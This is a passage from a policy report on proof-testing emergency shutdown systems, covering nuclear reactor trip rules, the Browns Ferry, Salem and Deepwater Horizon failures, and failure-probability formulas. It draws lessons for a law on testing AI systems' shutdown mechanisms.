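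Equipment that works too slowly can count as failed. In its licence for Dresden 2, an older boiling-water reactor in Illinois, the NRC treats rods that exceed the permitted scram time as inoperable, even though they still go in. The Westinghouse model has a similar rule for channels whose trip point has drifted. If a technician finds the setting outside the plant's preset tolerance, the plant must evaluate the channel before returning it to service. It must also reset the channel close to its intended value or declare it inoperable. Recording the setting before adjusting it is important because the adjustment erases the evidence of drift.

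One weakness is that the repair period starts only when a senior licensed operator determines that the equipment does not meet the requirement, and by then the fault may have existed for months. The NRC also acknowledges that a plant could move between overlapping repair deadlines "indefinitely" without ever restoring everything, so it requires administrative controls that limit the total time. Any law with several separate repair deadlines would need a similar limit.

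Plant staff run the tests and record the results, and NRC inspectors check a sample. Under the NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), inspectors at most sites review at least 30 to 35 surveillance and post-maintenance tests a year, a small share of those a plant runs, with a budget of roughly 181 to 207 hours. Other NRC guidance directs inspectors to systems that testing itself has compromised, through an inadequate test, a limit that was not met or equipment that staff did not return to its normal position afterwards.

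### Late tests and forgotten tests

The licence allows a plant to run a periodic test within 1.25 times the stated interval, so that a reactor need not shut down because a test is one day late. A test due every 92 days may therefore be run up to 115 days after the last one. Each interval is counted from the date of the last test, so a plant that used the full allowance every time would run its quarterly test only about three times a year. The allowance does not apply to a test that the licence requires only once, such as the rod-drop test before a restart.

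A plant that discovers it has missed a test may wait up to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, before declaring the equipment inoperable, so that it can run the test. It may do this only if it reasonably expects the equipment to pass, and it must evaluate and manage the risk if the delay exceeds 24 hours. If the equipment fails the test, or the time runs out before the test is done, the plant must declare the equipment inoperable immediately.

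This is generous, because for an 18-month calibration the wording allows another 18 months after someone notices the omission. The argument for it is that a missed test does not mean the device is broken, since most tests end in a pass, and shutting down a reactor in a hurry carries its own risks. The argument against it is that the plant that missed the test also judges whether there is a reasonable expectation of passing it. That judgement is probably sound for a system with a long record of passes, but a new system has no such record, so a fixed grace period of a few days would be safer.

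The rules are stricter for a reactor that is not running. With some exceptions, it may not start up until the required tests are up to date. Delaying startup does the public little harm but costs the owner a lot of money, so startup is a good time to require overdue tests.

### Browns Ferry: every rod could pass and the scram still fail

On June 28, 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama, manually scrammed it from about 35% power for planned maintenance. Of its 185 control rods, 76 did not go all the way in, nearly all of them on the east side of the core. The operators scrammed the reactor twice more, but some rods were still not fully in. The last of them went in on a fourth, automatic scram, about 15 minutes after the first.

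The rods and their drives were in working order. In this design, when water pressure pushes a rod up, the drive's piston pushes water out into large pipes shared by all the drives on one side of the core. These pipes, called the scram discharge volume, must be nearly empty before a scram. The pipes on the east side already held so much water that the pistons had no room to push out more. Some of that water drained between scrams, so each new attempt moved the rods further.

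The plant had sensors to warn of water in the pipes, but they were on a separate tank at the end of a long drain line. The water had not reached the tank, probably because a drain or vent was obstructed. The sensors correctly showed that the tank was empty, and a test would have found them in good order.

Scram-time tests could not reveal the problem either, because the plant tested one rod at a time. A single drive pushes out only a little water, which the shared pipes could hold even when they were far too full for a real scram, in which all the rods move together. A developer that tested an AI shutdown on one server at a time could similarly miss a shared bottleneck, such as a control system that cannot deliver thousands of stop commands at once.

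After the accident, the NRC ordered checks for water in the pipes, and later improvements to the drains and level sensors. Licences for boiling-water reactors now include regular tests of the vent and drain valves. Plants added these tests of the shared part rather than routinely scramming every rod at full power, which would put a heavy strain on the reactor. This seems sensible, though it protects only against shared weaknesses that someone has already identified.

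### Salem: a successful shutdown that hid a failure

In February 1983 the automatic trip at Salem 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey, failed twice within four days. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, neither of the two trip breakers opened on February 22 or February 25, although both had received the signal to open. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times.

On February 25 the operators took about 30 seconds to trip the reactor manually. On February 22 an operator had tripped it at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so when the rods fell, the staff took this for a normal trip and later restarted the reactor. They didn't discover the February 22 failure until they investigated the second one, although the plant's records already contained the data showing it.

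Each breaker has two devices that can open it: an undervoltage device, which acts when it loses power, and a shunt device, which acts when it receives power. At the time, the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage device, while the manual switch operated both, so the manual trip worked. The NRC attributed the failures to excessive wear in the undervoltage devices, caused by improper maintenance. Both breakers had the same design and maintenance, so the second added little protection.

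One device can mask a fault in the other, as with the two doors of the press brake. A test from the manual switch would open a breaker through its shunt device even if the undervoltage device had stopped working. Testing the undervoltage device separately would have been better, but one successful test could still have missed the wear, because a worn device may have just enough force to open the breaker during the test and then stick a week later.

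The NRC evaluated Salem before allowing it to restart, investigated the events and set up a task force on what they meant for other plants. In July 1983 it sent plant owners Generic Letter 83-28, which dealt with four weaknesses:

- Owners had to have a procedure for reviewing every unplanned trip before restarting, and enough recorded data to establish whether each part had worked.
- They had to test equipment after maintenance and keep up with the manufacturers' maintenance advice.
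- Westinghouse plants had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt device as well, so that it could open the breaker in two ways.
- Tests during operation had to check the two devices independently.

The current Westinghouse model still lists the undervoltage and shunt mechanisms separately from the breakers. If one mechanism fails, the plant has 48 hours to repair it, even though the other can still open the breaker.

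The review after each trip may be the most transferable of these changes. A real shutdown is strong evidence only if someone works out which parts of the path produced it. The February 22 event at Salem was in effect an unplanned test, and plant staff mistook a failure for a pass.

In 1985, the NRC reported new reliability problems with the breakers in a bulletin to all power reactor owners, *Undervoltage Trip Attachments of Westinghouse DB-50 Type Reactor Trip Breakers*. It asked for assurance that plants still without the automatic shunt connection were running force-margin tests. These tests measure how much force the undervoltage device has to spare, so they can reveal wear before the breaker sticks. Foley, Dean and Hennick, who reviewed the owners' replies for the NRC, confirm that plants with the new connection did not have to give this assurance. The bulletin came more than two years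 after Salem, so some plants had relied on the weaker arrangement all that time.

### A different way to stop

Engineers had worried for years that a reactor might fail to trip when it needed to, which they call an anticipated transient without scram. After Salem, the NRC settled the debate about this by adopting section 50.62 of its regulations in 1984. The section requires backup equipment that differs from the normal trip system, so that one design flaw or maintenance error is less likely to disable both.

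The requirement depends on the type of reactor. Pressurised-water plants must have separate equipment that starts the emergency supply of feedwater and stops the turbine, which limits the damage if the rods stay up. Those built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox, but not those built by Westinghouse, also need a second, different system for cutting power to the rods. Boiling-water plants need a second way of triggering rod insertion, a system that can inject neutron-absorbing boron into the reactor, and an automatic stop for the reactor's recirculation pumps.

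How much protection a backup adds depends on how much equipment it shares with the normal shutdown system. In a boiling-water reactor, the second trigger uses the same rods, drives and discharge pipes as the normal one, so the water in those pipes at Browns Ferry would have impeded it too. Injecting boron would have worked because it stops the chain reaction without moving the rods.

The same limit applies inside the trip system. The NRC's *Issue 115*, an analysis of Westinghouse's solid-state protection system, lists the parts that all trips share even though their sensors and trip devices differ, including some of the logic cards and most of the mechanical parts of the breakers. A drafter who requires two independent ways to stop an AI system should therefore also require a list of what the two ways share.

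Section 50.62 requires the backup equipment to be reliable but sets no test interval. In this report's terms, it imposes a capability duty with a quality standard, while the normal shutdown system has a detailed test duty. Giving the normal system stricter test rules is defensible, but hidden failures accumulate in backup equipment too.

### Letting the plant change the interval

The intervals in the table are longer than they used to be. Earlier editions of the Westinghouse model had plants test a logic train or a breaker every 31 days and each channel every 92. The NRC has since accepted industry risk studies supporting longer intervals. The NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.3.8, Engineered Safety Feature Actuation System (ESFAS) Instrumentation* (2015) lists one of the resulting changes under the title "Surveillance Test Interval Extensions". Another proposal, from an industry group, the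 Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF, 2002), drew on studies of both test intervals and repair times. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specification Improvement* (2007) gave boiling-water plants a standard way to make a similar change to how often they move their control rods slightly to show that the rods are free. For fully withdrawn rods, the interval went from 7 days to 31.

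The Westinghouse model now includes the Surveillance Frequency Control Program as an alternative to most of its fixed test intervals. A plant that adopts the program moves its intervals out of the licence and into a list that it maintains itself. It can then change an interval without an NRC licence amendment, provided it follows an NRC-approved method. The plant estimates how the change would affect the risk of an accident, reviews the equipment's past test results, submits the change to a panel of its own experts and monitors the equipment afterwards. The duty to test and the consequences of a failure stay in the licence.

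Under a related programme, a plant may calculate a longer repair deadline based on its current level of risk, up to 30 days. It must recalculate the deadline when the plant's condition changes, within 12 hours at most if the change was unplanned.

The argument for longer intervals is based partly on the harm that tests do. While a plant tests one logic train, only the other can trip the reactor automatically. If every test took the full four hours allowed, a plant would spend about 47 hours a year in that state with the old 31-day interval, and about 16 with the 92-day interval. Tests also wear out equipment, and a technician's mistake can trip the reactor or leave a device switched off. A plant that tests its most reliable equipment less often can also give more attention to parts that do fail.

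But a longer interval can leave a hidden failure in place for longer. The next section gives the formula for weighing these effects. Its result depends on estimates, and the hardest to make is how often supposedly independent parts will fail together. In its analysis of the Westinghouse protection system, the NRC assumed that about 1% of failures would be shared. At Salem, a shared failure disabled both breakers twice in one week. One plant's experience doesn't disprove an average, but errors in the 1% figure matter a great deal because a system with two trains seldom fails except through a shared failure.

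Longer intervals also produce fewer test results, so the plant's owner takes longer to notice errors in its estimates. The owner has a conflict of interest because it calculates the interval and saves money if the interval is longer. The NRC's inspections and its approval of the method reduce this conflict but do not remove it.

Risk calculations can also be a reason to leave a system as it is. In a cost-benefit study of ways to make the Westinghouse trip logic more reliable, the NRC proposed no new requirements and offered its findings to the industry as a basis for voluntary improvements.

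The flexible approach seems reasonable for reactors, because plants had decades of recorded tests on similar equipment before the NRC let them set their own intervals. AI developers have much shorter records, on software that changes every few months. A law for AI systems could start with fixed intervals and allow longer ones once the operator has enough test results to justify them. A maximum interval would also be wise. The NRC set a maximum for calculated repair deadlines, which limits the damage if the calculation is wrong.

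## Calculating how often to test and what a passed test proves

Engineers choose test intervals for reactors and factory machines by calculating the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety device does not work when needed in an emergency. A drafter can do this calculation by hand.

Take one device that develops hidden failures at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per hour. A technician tests it every T hours and repairs any fault. The device works straight after a test, and t hours later the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. This chance therefore rises in an almost straight line from zero to λT, drops back to zero at the next test and starts rising again. Its average is half the peak:

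> average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

This is also the share of time that the device is broken without anyone knowing, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in their lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. A fault can arise at any point between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval.

If λ is 2 failures per million hours, yearly tests make T 8,760 hours and the result 0.0088, or about 77 hours of unnoticed failure a year. Quarterly tests lower it to 0.0022, or 19 hours. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a device with this failure rate would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. An operator with a single device may never see it fail, and its test record would then match that of a perfect device. Engineers therefore have to estimate λ from larger groups of devices. Yearly tests of 25 such devices would find a failure about every two years.

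HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the formula to devices that face a real demand no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as they are tested. Most emergency shutdowns meet both conditions.

### From a target to an interval

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electrical or programmable equipment, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for the process industry. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that emergencies rarely call on, SIL 1 requires an average probability of failure below 0.1. Each further level divides the limit by ten, down to 0.0001 for SIL 4. (For functions in frequent use, IEC 61508 counts failures per hour instead, as the performance levels for machinery do.)

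By this measure, the example device only just meets SIL 2 with yearly tests. The same formula gives the longest acceptable test interval for a target probability and failure rate, 2 × target ÷ λ. For this device, that is 10,000 hours (about fourteen months) for a target of 0.01 and 1,000 hours (about six weeks) for 0.001. According to *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, a guide from the consultancy Risknowlogy, IEC 61511 requires operators to set their test intervals from this calculation.

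A statute could do the same by fixing the target and letting the operator set the test interval. Less reliable equipment would then need more frequent tests. But an operator who halved the estimate of the failure rate λ would be allowed to double the interval, so the statute would have to specify what data the estimate may rest on and who checks it.

Frequent testing alone does not qualify a device for a high SIL. Monthly tests would reduce the example device's average probability of failure on demand to 0.0007, within the limit for SIL 3, but the standard also has rules on redundancy and the design process. Safety integrity covers systematic failures, such as those of software, as well as random hardware failures (IEC, 2022). A statute that cites IEC 61508 should name the edition, because the third is expected in early 2027 (61508 Association, *Standards Development*).

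If the parts of a shutdown path fail independently and their failure probabilities are small, the path's failure probability is roughly their sum. Lundteigen and Rausand add the probabilities for sensors, logic and valves, and the probability that staff fail to order a stop in an emergency belongs in the same sum. If that probability is one in ten, the path fails about 11% of the time with yearly tests of the example device and about 10% with quarterly tests, so almost all the possible improvement is in the staff's decision.

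### A test that misses part of the path

The calculations so far assume that every test finds every fault. According to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, this requires that the test reproduce the conditions of a real demand, reveal all hidden failures and cause no new ones, and that the repair leave the device as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic but sometimes close enough.

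Real tests have a test coverage, C, which is the share of possible hidden failures that they would reveal. The other failures stay in the device until an emergency exposes them or someone overhauls or replaces it. If that happens after L hours, these failures accumulate over L instead of T:

> average probability of failure on demand ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

The table applies this to the example device over ten years of service.

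| Test coverage | Yearly tests | Quarterly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0088 | 0.0022 | 0.0007 |
| 90% | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 70% | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

At 70% coverage, changing from yearly to quarterly tests lowers the probability of failure only from 0.032 to 0.028, because 0.026 comes from failures that the test can't detect at any frequency. Raising coverage to 90% while still testing yearly lowers it to 0.017, with a quarter as many tests as the quarterly schedule. Testing more of the path can therefore matter more than testing more often, and a law that specifies only the interval doesn't set how much of the path must be tested.

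The ten-year average also does not show that the probability of failure rises over time. By the end of the tenth year, failures that the test misses contribute about 0.05 on their own. Where a required test misses some failures, the rule should therefore also limit L by requiring an overhaul or a complete test after a set number of years.

Many operators test a chemical plant's shutdown valve only partially, because closing it completely usually stops production and restarting the plant carries some risk. They move the valve 10% or 20% of the way, which shows that it is not stuck but not that it would seal. If such a test covers 70% of failures and the plant runs it every quarter, with a complete test every year, the probability for the example device falls from 0.0088 to 0.0042. The plant could instead save money by keeping the quarterly partial tests and running the complete test only every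 33 months, which would bring the probability back to 0.0088. Rausand and Lundteigen describe both strategies. A law that accepts partial tests should specify whether the operator may then postpone the complete ones.

Coverage is itself an estimate. Engineers list the ways a device can fail, estimate what share of hidden failures each accounts for and how likely the test is to reveal it, then multiply the two figures for each and add up the results. Suppose 60% of a valve's hidden failures are sticking, which the partial test reveals 95% of the time. Another 30% are leaks, which it never reveals, and 10% are slow closing, which it reveals half the time. The coverage is then 62%. Manufacturers sometimes supply a figure, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn in *Testing and Maintenance* that it may need checking against the actual test conditions. A regulator should ask for the list used to calculate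 the figure, so that an assessor can dispute individual entries. Any list omits failures that nobody has thought of, such as the water in the pipes at Browns Ferry, so the true coverage is probably lower than the calculated one.

Changing the timing of partial tests helps much less. In one example in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010), spacing the same number of tests unevenly lowered the average probability of failure by about 10%.

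### Tests that disable what they test

The formula so far favours ever more frequent tests. In practice a test often puts the device out of action while it lasts, as when a reactor plant tests one of its two logic trains. Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, a study for the NRC, include this cost. If each test disables the device for τ (tau) hours, the device is unavailable for a further fraction τ/T of the time:

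> unavailability ≈ λT/2 + τ/T

A longer test interval increases the unavailability caused by hidden failures and reduces the unavailability caused by testing. Total unavailability is lowest when the two are equal, at T = √(2τ/λ), where T is the test interval, τ is the time the system is out of service for each test, and λ is the rate of hidden failures.

For a two-hour test and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, this gives a test interval of 632 hours, or about 26 days, and an unavailability of 0.0063. Quarterly tests would raise the unavailability to 0.012 and weekly tests to 0.013, so a law that required weekly tests to improve safety would leave the shutdown slightly less available than one that required quarterly tests.

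The exact interval matters little near the optimum, since doubling or halving it raises unavailability by only a quarter. Lofgren and colleagues give the example of a device that takes four hours to test. Engineers know its failure rate only to within a factor of about three either way, so the best interval could be anywhere from 894 to 2,828 hours. An operator who used the middle estimate of 1,633 hours would raise unavailability by less than 20% above the minimum, even if the best interval were at either end of that range. A drafter who has only a rough failure rate can therefore still choose sensibly between a month and a year.

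It helps more if staff can break off a test when a real emergency occurs. To account for this, Lofgren and colleagues multiply τ by the chance that staff fail to break off the test. If staff succeed nine times out of ten, the two-hour test counts as 0.2 hours. The best interval between tests drops to about eight days, and the unavailability drops to 0.002, a third of what it was. A law could reasonably require that a real stop command override any drill in progress.

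The people who run the test also make mistakes. *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval* models two of them, passing a broken system and leaving a working one broken. A technician who forgets to reconnect the device leaves it disabled until the next test. If this happens after one test in a hundred, it adds about 0.01 to the unavailability whatever the interval, more than the hidden failures and the test time put together. Having a second person check the device afterwards takes little effort by comparison.

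Repairs can add more to the chance that a shutdown fails than hidden failures do. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of devices, either of which can stop a plant, with yearly tests and repairs that last a month. Hidden failures create a probability of about 0.00003 that the shutdown won't work when needed. If the operator disconnects both devices whenever one needs repair and keeps the plant running, the repairs add about 0.0015, more than fifty times as much. Disconnecting only the broken device reduces the addition to 0.00004, and stopping the plant removes it. An operator who disconnects both devices could pass every test on time and still have an unreliable shutdown, which is a good argument for repair deadlines like those in a reactor licence.

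### Two devices with one weakness

Such a pair fails only when both devices have failed, so its average probability of failure is far lower, about (λT)²/3 if a technician tests both at the same time. For two of the example devices tested yearly, this is 0.0001, compared with 0.0088 for one alone. Adding a second device seems a very cheap way to make a shutdown almost a hundred times more reliable.

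The result holds only if the devices fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several devices, as poor maintenance did to both breakers at Salem. Engineers usually allow for this with a fraction β (beta), the share of each device's failures that also disables the others. These shared failures add βλT/2 to the result, the same as for a single device with failure rate βλ.

With a β of 1%, roughly what the NRC assumed for the Westinghouse protection system, the pair's probability of failure is 0.0002. With a β of 10%, it is 0.001, ten times the figure for independent devices. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of three devices, two of which must work, shared failures account for about 87% of the total when β is 10%. Adding a fourth device would barely affect these shared failures.

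If a plant tests one device halfway between two tests of the other, the next test of either can reveal a shared fault, so the fault lasts about half as long. This works only if staff who find a fault in one device check the other immediately. Staggering the tests also reduces the chance that a technician makes the same mistake on both devices.

Two servers running the same shutdown program have a β close to 100% for programming errors. The second server protects against a broken disk or a power cut, but a programming error will produce the same wrong output on both.

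### What a clean record proves

The probabilities above come from estimated failure rates. A regulator may prefer to judge a shutdown by how it has performed, but that usually proves much less than people expect.

A device that fails with probability p on each demand passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, it would pass 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. So 299 passes without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 1%. The confidence level means that a device with a failure probability of 1% or more would produce such a record at most one time in twenty, not that the claim is 95% likely to be true.

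Jose (2023), writing on quality control, gives the general formula:

> number of passes = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability)

Here reliability is the chance of passing a single test, and ln is the natural logarithm. In his example, 59 passes support a reliability of 95% at 95% confidence.

| Passes with no failure | Failure probability excluded at 95% confidence | Time needed with monthly tests |
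|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% or more | 1 year |
| 59 | 5% or more | 5 years |
| 299 | 1% or more | 25 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more | 250 years |

A year of monthly passes supports only the claim that the shutdown fails in fewer than about 22% of emergencies. A regulator who received twelve perfect reports would probably assume it was much more reliable. The reports are still useful because they rule out a shutdown that fails half the time, which would pass twelve tests in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts.

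Operators of valves and relays can make stronger claims because they pool records from thousands of similar devices. AI developers have little to pool because each has built its own shutdown path and few publish results. A law requiring common test definitions and shared records would let evidence accumulate faster, though one company's results would be only limited evidence about another company's system.

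Allowing one failure raises the number of tests needed to support the same claim from 299 to 473. After a failure, developers usually fix the fault and would like to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. By the simple arithmetic used here, an operator whose tenth test failed would then need 463 more passes. After a late failure, restarting from zero can require more tests than keeping the record, so a strict rule would require whichever number of remaining tests is larger.

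### Software that changes every week

All these results rest on assumptions, and an AI service with weekly updates breaks most of them.

One assumption is a constant failure rate. The survey of ground-fault outlets suggests that this can be wrong even for simple hardware. In the newest homes, 2.9% of outlets had failed after about one year. At a constant rate, that would become roughly 45% after twenty years, far more than the 13.5% in the oldest homes. Owners had presumably replaced some outlets, but many of the faults in new homes had probably been there since installation, like the wiring mistakes that the laboratory found. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add a fixed term to the formula to account for defects that exist from the start and that the tests do not examine.

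Programming errors are of this kind. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* contrasts hardware, for which engineers developed the average probability of failure on demand, with software that acts on demand. In the usual model, such software has the same chance of failing at every demand, however long it has been in service. Running the same test monthly instead of yearly will not reveal an error that the test never triggers, so finding that error requires a different test.

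However, the software's environment does change. A login certificate expires, someone withdraws a permission, or a team moves some of the copies to new servers. The resulting faults arise over time and stay hidden, so λT/2 describes them reasonably well, and regular tests are the right protection.

Each update adds a new risk of breaking the shutdown. Suppose a developer releases updates weekly and one in 500 breaks it. With quarterly tests, the average chance that the shutdown is broken at any moment is about 0.013, which is worse than for the example device with yearly tests. Testing every update before release prevents any fault in it that the test can find from reaching users. The law should therefore require a new test after any change that could affect the shutdown, alongside the regular tests for faults that arise without a change.

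Frequent updates also weaken a record of passed tests as evidence. If a service is updated weekly, twelve monthly passes cover twelve different versions and leave about forty untested. To support a failure probability below 1% for each version from tests alone, the developer would need 299 passes a week, or about 43 a day. An automatic check that a stop command reaches a test server could run that often, but nobody would shut down a live service so frequently.

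Automatic checks are also rarely independent. If a program sends the same simulated alarm to the same server 299 times in one night, the result is closer to one test than to 299. Salako and Zhao (2022) examined this problem in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, using a nuclear plant's protection system as their example. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with an undesirably high failure probability can still be very likely to get through extensive testing without failing.

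A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that under some kinds of doubt about whether the tests are independent, further passes eventually lower confidence in the software. A record with a few failures can then be more reassuring than a perfect one, probably because a very long run of passes starts to suggest that the tests are repeating one another. Varying the time of day, the load, the kind of alarm and the staff on duty makes each pass stronger evidence.

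The formulas also assume that emergencies and faults in the shutdown are independent. An intruder who takes over an AI service may disable its shutdown first, so the shutdown would be more likely to fail in that emergency than in a routine test. The failure rate from routine tests doesn't measure this risk.

Statistics alone therefore cannot support a strong claim about such a system, so an assessor also needs evidence about its design. The most useful step is probably to build the shutdown path as a small, separate program that the weekly updates cannot alter. Earlier passed tests then still count for that program, and the developer has to retest only its connections to the rest of the service. The assessor can check the separation by looking at who has permission to change the program and what it shares with the service it is supposed to stop.

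IEC 61508 combines the two kinds of evidence by requiring quality control and failure analysis as well as a probability. According to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft third edition clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" (a grade for protection against built-in errors) that its equipment achieves. A statute for AI could make a similar distinction by requiring test records for faults that develop over time and a design review for errors present from the start.

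## Making the test resemble the emergency: blowout preventers on oil rigs

A shutdown system can pass every test and still fail in an emergency if the tests are less demanding than the emergency. For example, a battery may show the right voltage with nothing connected to it but fail as soon as it has to move a valve. The problem is extreme in offshore drilling, because the emergency is a well out of control and nobody will cause one to test the equipment.

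A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of a well, often on the seafloor, that closes the well if oil and gas start to flow up it. On April 20, 2010, the blowout preventer of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon failed to seal the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for almost three months. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* in 2014. The report draws on test results that most earlier investigations did not have.

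### What the ram has to cut

During drilling there is usually a pipe in the well. Some parts of a blowout preventer, called annular preventers and pipe rams, press rubber seals around the pipe. In an emergency, the two blades of the blind shear ram move in from opposite sides, cut the pipe and then seal the full width of the well. They usually cannot cut the thick threaded joints between lengths of pipe, so the crew has to keep those joints away from the blades.

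The crew could close the ram from panels on the rig. The "deadman" was an automatic backup for a rig that could no longer send commands. Once the crew had armed it, computers on the seafloor watched for three losses:

1. electrical power and communication from the rig
2. communication between the blowout preventer's two control pods
3. hydraulic pressure from the rig

If all three occurred together, the computers would switch to batteries and open valves that let stored hydraulic fluid drive the ram shut. The two pods, blue and yellow, each had two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to do all of this alone.

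### What the companies had tested

Before the accident, US regulations required regular tests of some blowout preventer functions, but neither the regulations nor the industry's recommended practices required a test of the deadman. BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, ran weekly tests of the parts they needed for daily drilling. The CSB found that these tests could not have revealed the faults in the emergency system.

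The ram had one closing function for an empty well and a stronger one for cutting pipe, each with its own control valve. The deadman used the stronger one. A crew could therefore have closed the ram on an empty well every week without using the valve the deadman depended on.

### Why the well stayed open

At about 9:43 p.m. the crew closed an annular preventer, but it did not seal, probably because the flow had eroded its rubber. A pipe ram closed about four minutes later and stopped the flow. The first explosions came at about 9:49 and probably cut the power, communication and hydraulic lines, which should have triggered the deadman.

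The blue pod could not respond. The CSB believes that missing or disconnected wires made it register a loss of power and communication as soon as the crew armed the deadman. The pod then ran on its 27-volt battery while waiting for hydraulic pressure to fail, and the battery went flat before the day of the blowout.

In the yellow pod, the valve for the ram had two electric coils, either of which could open it alone. Someone had miswired them, so when both were on, their magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut. But one of the pod's two computers had a failing 9-volt battery and probably never switched on its coil, so the other coil opened the valve. Replacing the battery without correcting the wiring would have disabled the pod.

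The shear ram therefore probably started to close, but the pipe had bent partly out of the blades' reach. The ram squeezed and punctured the pipe without cutting it through, and the flow resumed minutes after the pipe ram had stopped it.

The CSB thinks closing the pipe ram bent the pipe. Pressure stayed high inside the pipe but dropped outside it, above the ram, as fluid escaped onto the rig. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the outer side of a slight curve has a larger area than the inner side. High internal pressure therefore pushes harder on the outer side and increases the curve until the pipe buckles.

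Other investigators disagreed about the cause and the timing. Earlier reports attributed the buckling to forces on the ends of the pipe or the force of the flow, and assumed that it had happened days later, according to the trade magazine Drilling Contractor. The ram could also have closed on April 22, when a remotely operated underwater vehicle triggered another automatic function. Video supports that activation but doesn't show whether the ram had already closed. Transocean argued that the blue pod's battery ran down only after the pod had worked. The CSB rejects this theory but concedes that it cannot rule out some of the others. The accounts agree that a ram designed for centred pipe closed on pipe that was off-centre.

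### Two gaps in the testing

Nobody had to test the deadman's full sequence, from the loss of the rig's signals to the closing of the ram, so wiring and battery faults in the pods could stay hidden. A full test might have found them, but it would not have revealed the problem with the bent pipe, because crews test the ram in a quiet well, with the pipe straight or absent.

Even a full test can miss faults in a system with backups, because one working computer out of four is enough to pass. In forensic tests after the accident, the yellow pod closed the ram in all three trials of the deadman, despite the miswired valve. The only sign of trouble was a delay in the first trial, which apparently lasted until the weak battery died. An operator should therefore test each channel separately and record how long each one takes.

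The forensic tests also had faults. The equipment powered both coils when the testers meant to power one, and only one when they meant to power both. They tested the 9-volt battery first without a load and then with an unrealistic one. The battery clearly failed only when a later team applied the load it would have had in use.

Besides bent pipe, the ram's design also did not cover the larger pipe that the rig used for most of the drilling at Macondo. This pipe was 6⅝ inches in diameter, and by the manufacturer's own method of calculation, the ram could not reliably cut it. At least one senior supervisor knew this. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with a second, stronger ram and then close the blind shear ram, but the deadman could not carry out those two steps. The ram had cut pipe of this size once, in 2003, but by the arithmetic in the last section, a single success rules out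 only failure probabilities of 95% or more. On the day of the accident, the pipe in the ram was 5½ inches in diameter, so pipe size did not cause the failure.

The industry also usually assumed that the annular preventers, the first safeguard, would be open when the ram, the last one, had to cut. Open preventers keep the pressure lower. The CSB calculates that if the annular preventer had sealed the well as intended, the ram probably could not have cut even centred 5½-inch pipe.

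Testing each safeguard separately doesn't reveal this kind of conflict. An AI company that locks all staff accounts at the first sign of an intruder may lock out the person who is supposed to order the shutdown. A law can require the operator to list the conditions in which the shutdown must work, including those that earlier emergency measures would create, and to test the shutdown under them where safe.

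### The present rules

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), created after the accident, enforces the rules for US offshore wells, which are in Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 250, Subpart G. Most of the test schedule is in one section, *What are the BOP system testing requirements?*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. The table shows the main requirements for a blowout preventer (BOP) on the seafloor, as of August 2026.

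| Evidence | When | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure test | Every 14 days, or every 30 for blind shear rams | A low pressure, then a high one, each for 5 minutes |
| Function test of annular preventers and pipe rams | Every 7 days between pressure tests | The part has to operate |
| Function test of shear rams | Every 14 days | The part has to operate |
| Separate tests of the deadman, autoshear and emergency disconnect | Before installation | On the surface |
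| Deadman test on the seafloor | At the initial test there | Well secured, closure confirmed at 1,000 psi for 5 minutes |
| Proof that the ram can cut the pipe | Before the operation | An independent third party verifies it |

Autoshear closes the ram if the upper part of the blowout preventer comes loose. The emergency disconnect lets the crew close the ram and release the rig from the well.

The deadman test on the seafloor largely closes the first gap. The operator must base the procedure on drawings of the actual circuits and record how much hydraulic pressure is left after the test, which shows how much was in reserve. But the rules require this test only at the start, unless BSEE's district manager orders more. A battery that drained a month later, as the blue pod's could have, might go unnoticed until the next well. The section also does not explicitly require a separate deadman test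 for each pod. In 2014 the CSB warned that the tests introduced after the accident could still miss faults like those on the Deepwater Horizon.

The rules address the second gap by testing the difficult conditions separately. The high-pressure test for rams uses either their full rated pressure or 500 psi more than the highest pressure expected at the surface. The deadman test uses 1,000 psi, far below the pressure in the Macondo drill pipe, which rose above 5,000 psi when the pipe ram sealed.

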